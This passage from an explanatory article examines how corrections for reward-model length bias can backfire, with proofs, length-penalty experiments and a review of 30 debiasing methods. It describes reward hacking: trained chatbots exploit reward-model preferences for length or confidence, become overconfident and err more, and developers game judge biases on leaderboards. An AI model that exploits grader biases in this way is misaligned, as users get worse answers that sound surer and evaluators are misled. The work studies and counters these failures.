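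Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a construction in which a reward model gives equal weight to length, confidence and quality, but only quality matters. The three are uncorrelated in the audit set, so the regression correctly estimates the length coefficient and the correction removes length from the score entirely. The developer then trains one of four starting chatbots, which differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. The table uses β = 1 and a correlation of 0.1, though the proof only requires the correlation to be small and positive.

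| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The changes compare training on the corrected reward with training on the original one. The reward model, the correction and the audit set are the same in every row, so no statistic computed from the audit set can distinguish the outcomes, even if it uses the true quality of every response. Adding features or test pairs to the audit set doesn't help.

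Confidence falls in this table, although the term "bias substitution" suggests that the chatbot exploits another bias instead of length. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in an untargeted bias as substitution if quality doesn't improve. Confidence would rise if the chatbot's longer answers were less confident, which is plausible because hedging adds words.

The proof also relies on an audit set that differs from the starting chatbot's own responses. If the two match and the developer knows β, the developer can predict the result of training by giving more weight to responses with high rewards. The prediction becomes unreliable if training favours responses that the starting chatbot rarely writes.

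### What happened in experiments

Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty by training a small chatbot, Llama 3.2 3B, against a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and repeated each version four times with different random seeds.

| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
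| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, and the multiple-choice test showed no harm. But with the larger penalty, the chatbot got far more open-ended questions wrong while stating slightly more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. There was no clear change in how often the chatbot gave in when a user challenged its answer.

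The size of the damage is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the 41% runs from 29% to 52%. The explanation is even less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that training shifted towards confidence because reward models prefer confident answers and a length penalty discourages hedging, but they did not measure whether the reward model's preference for confidence played a larger part after the penalty. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence came from extra mistakes. Lamparth and colleagues also chose the size of the penalty by hand instead of estimating it with a regression, and a smaller penalty might have done less harm.

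They also tested corrections without training, by having reward models choose the best of 64 responses to each prompt. The smooth-curve correction, which had nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between reward and length, gave mixed results. On AlpacaEval, the responses chosen after correction beat those chosen before it for two of the five reward models, lost for two, and roughly tied for the other. The differences were all under two percentage points. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the correction lowered the accuracy of one reward model's choices from 71.5% to 67.9%.

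An alternative is to change the reward model's activations. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared a reward model's activations for wordy and concise correct answers to the same questions. They used the average difference as a direction representing wordiness, and removed the component along that direction before the model computed its reward. The analyst doesn't need to know the shape of the relationship between length and reward. In the best-of-64 test on AlpacaEval, this method improved the choices of four of the five reward models but made the fifth's worse, with a win rate of 46.2% against its uncorrected choices.

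Fein and colleagues also found that overcorrection already occurs in practice. They compared how often reward models preferred a correct answer to a wrong one when the correct answer was concise and when it was wordy. An older model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove a preference for length, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. They had the opposite bias, like the adjusted grader with a weight of −0.28 on length.

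### How to show that a correction works

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference training and found that none had enough reported evidence to certify success by the reviewers' standard. For five methods, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the fall appeared only in the researchers' own tests. Twelve others improved the quality of trained or selected outputs, but their papers did not report whether other biases had changed. The papers on the remaining 13 did not measure quality on such outputs. Some of the methods may still work well, since the finding is about missing evidence.

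Their remedy is to test the responses that the corrected reward produces. The developer briefly trains a chatbot with the original reward and again with the corrected one, or uses each reward to pick the best of many responses. The developer compares the two sets of responses on quality and on biases that the correction did not target. For a length correction, those biases should include at least confidence and sycophancy. A judge that shares the reward model's criteria is a poor measure of quality because it may also share the model's mistakes. Since the starting chatbot matters so much, the developer should repeat the test with at least two starting chatbots from different families.

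If quality falls, the developer can try subtracting only part of the fitted contribution, such as a quarter or a half. If some fraction improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, length was probably a real indicator of quality. In the running example's model of training, subtracting any fraction reduces substance, because long responses have more of it.

The developer should also report the standard deviation of the rewards before and after correction. In the running example, subtracting 0.48 L reduces it from 1 to 0.84. Rewards that vary less have less influence relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting chatbot, so training may change the chatbot less just because the scale has shrunk. Accuracy at ranking pairs wouldn't reveal this, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the rankings unchanged.

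Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring quality and the other biases after training is enough to distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection. This is nearly true by definition, because they define the three outcomes by those measurements. The test also covers only the biases on the developer's list, so a chatbot that starts flattering users more will pass if nobody measures flattery.

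### Ranking chatbots and training them

The impossibility result applies directly to training and to choosing among many responses by reward. It doesn't apply in the same way to AlpacaEval or Chatbot Arena, because they evaluate responses that chatbots write, and adjusting the scores doesn't change those responses. A leaderboard can still overcorrect for length if longer responses tend to have more substance.

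This distinction weakens once developers train chatbots to do well on the leaderboard. In the AlpacaEval data, the chatbots that fell furthest in the ranking after length control were open models trained against rewards, which is consistent with their developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer responses. Developers could exploit an adjusted ranking through any features the adjustment leaves out. Dubois and colleagues suggest also using their adjustment in training. A developer who did so would need to check the trained chatbot's responses, even if the adjusted scores matched people's votes well.
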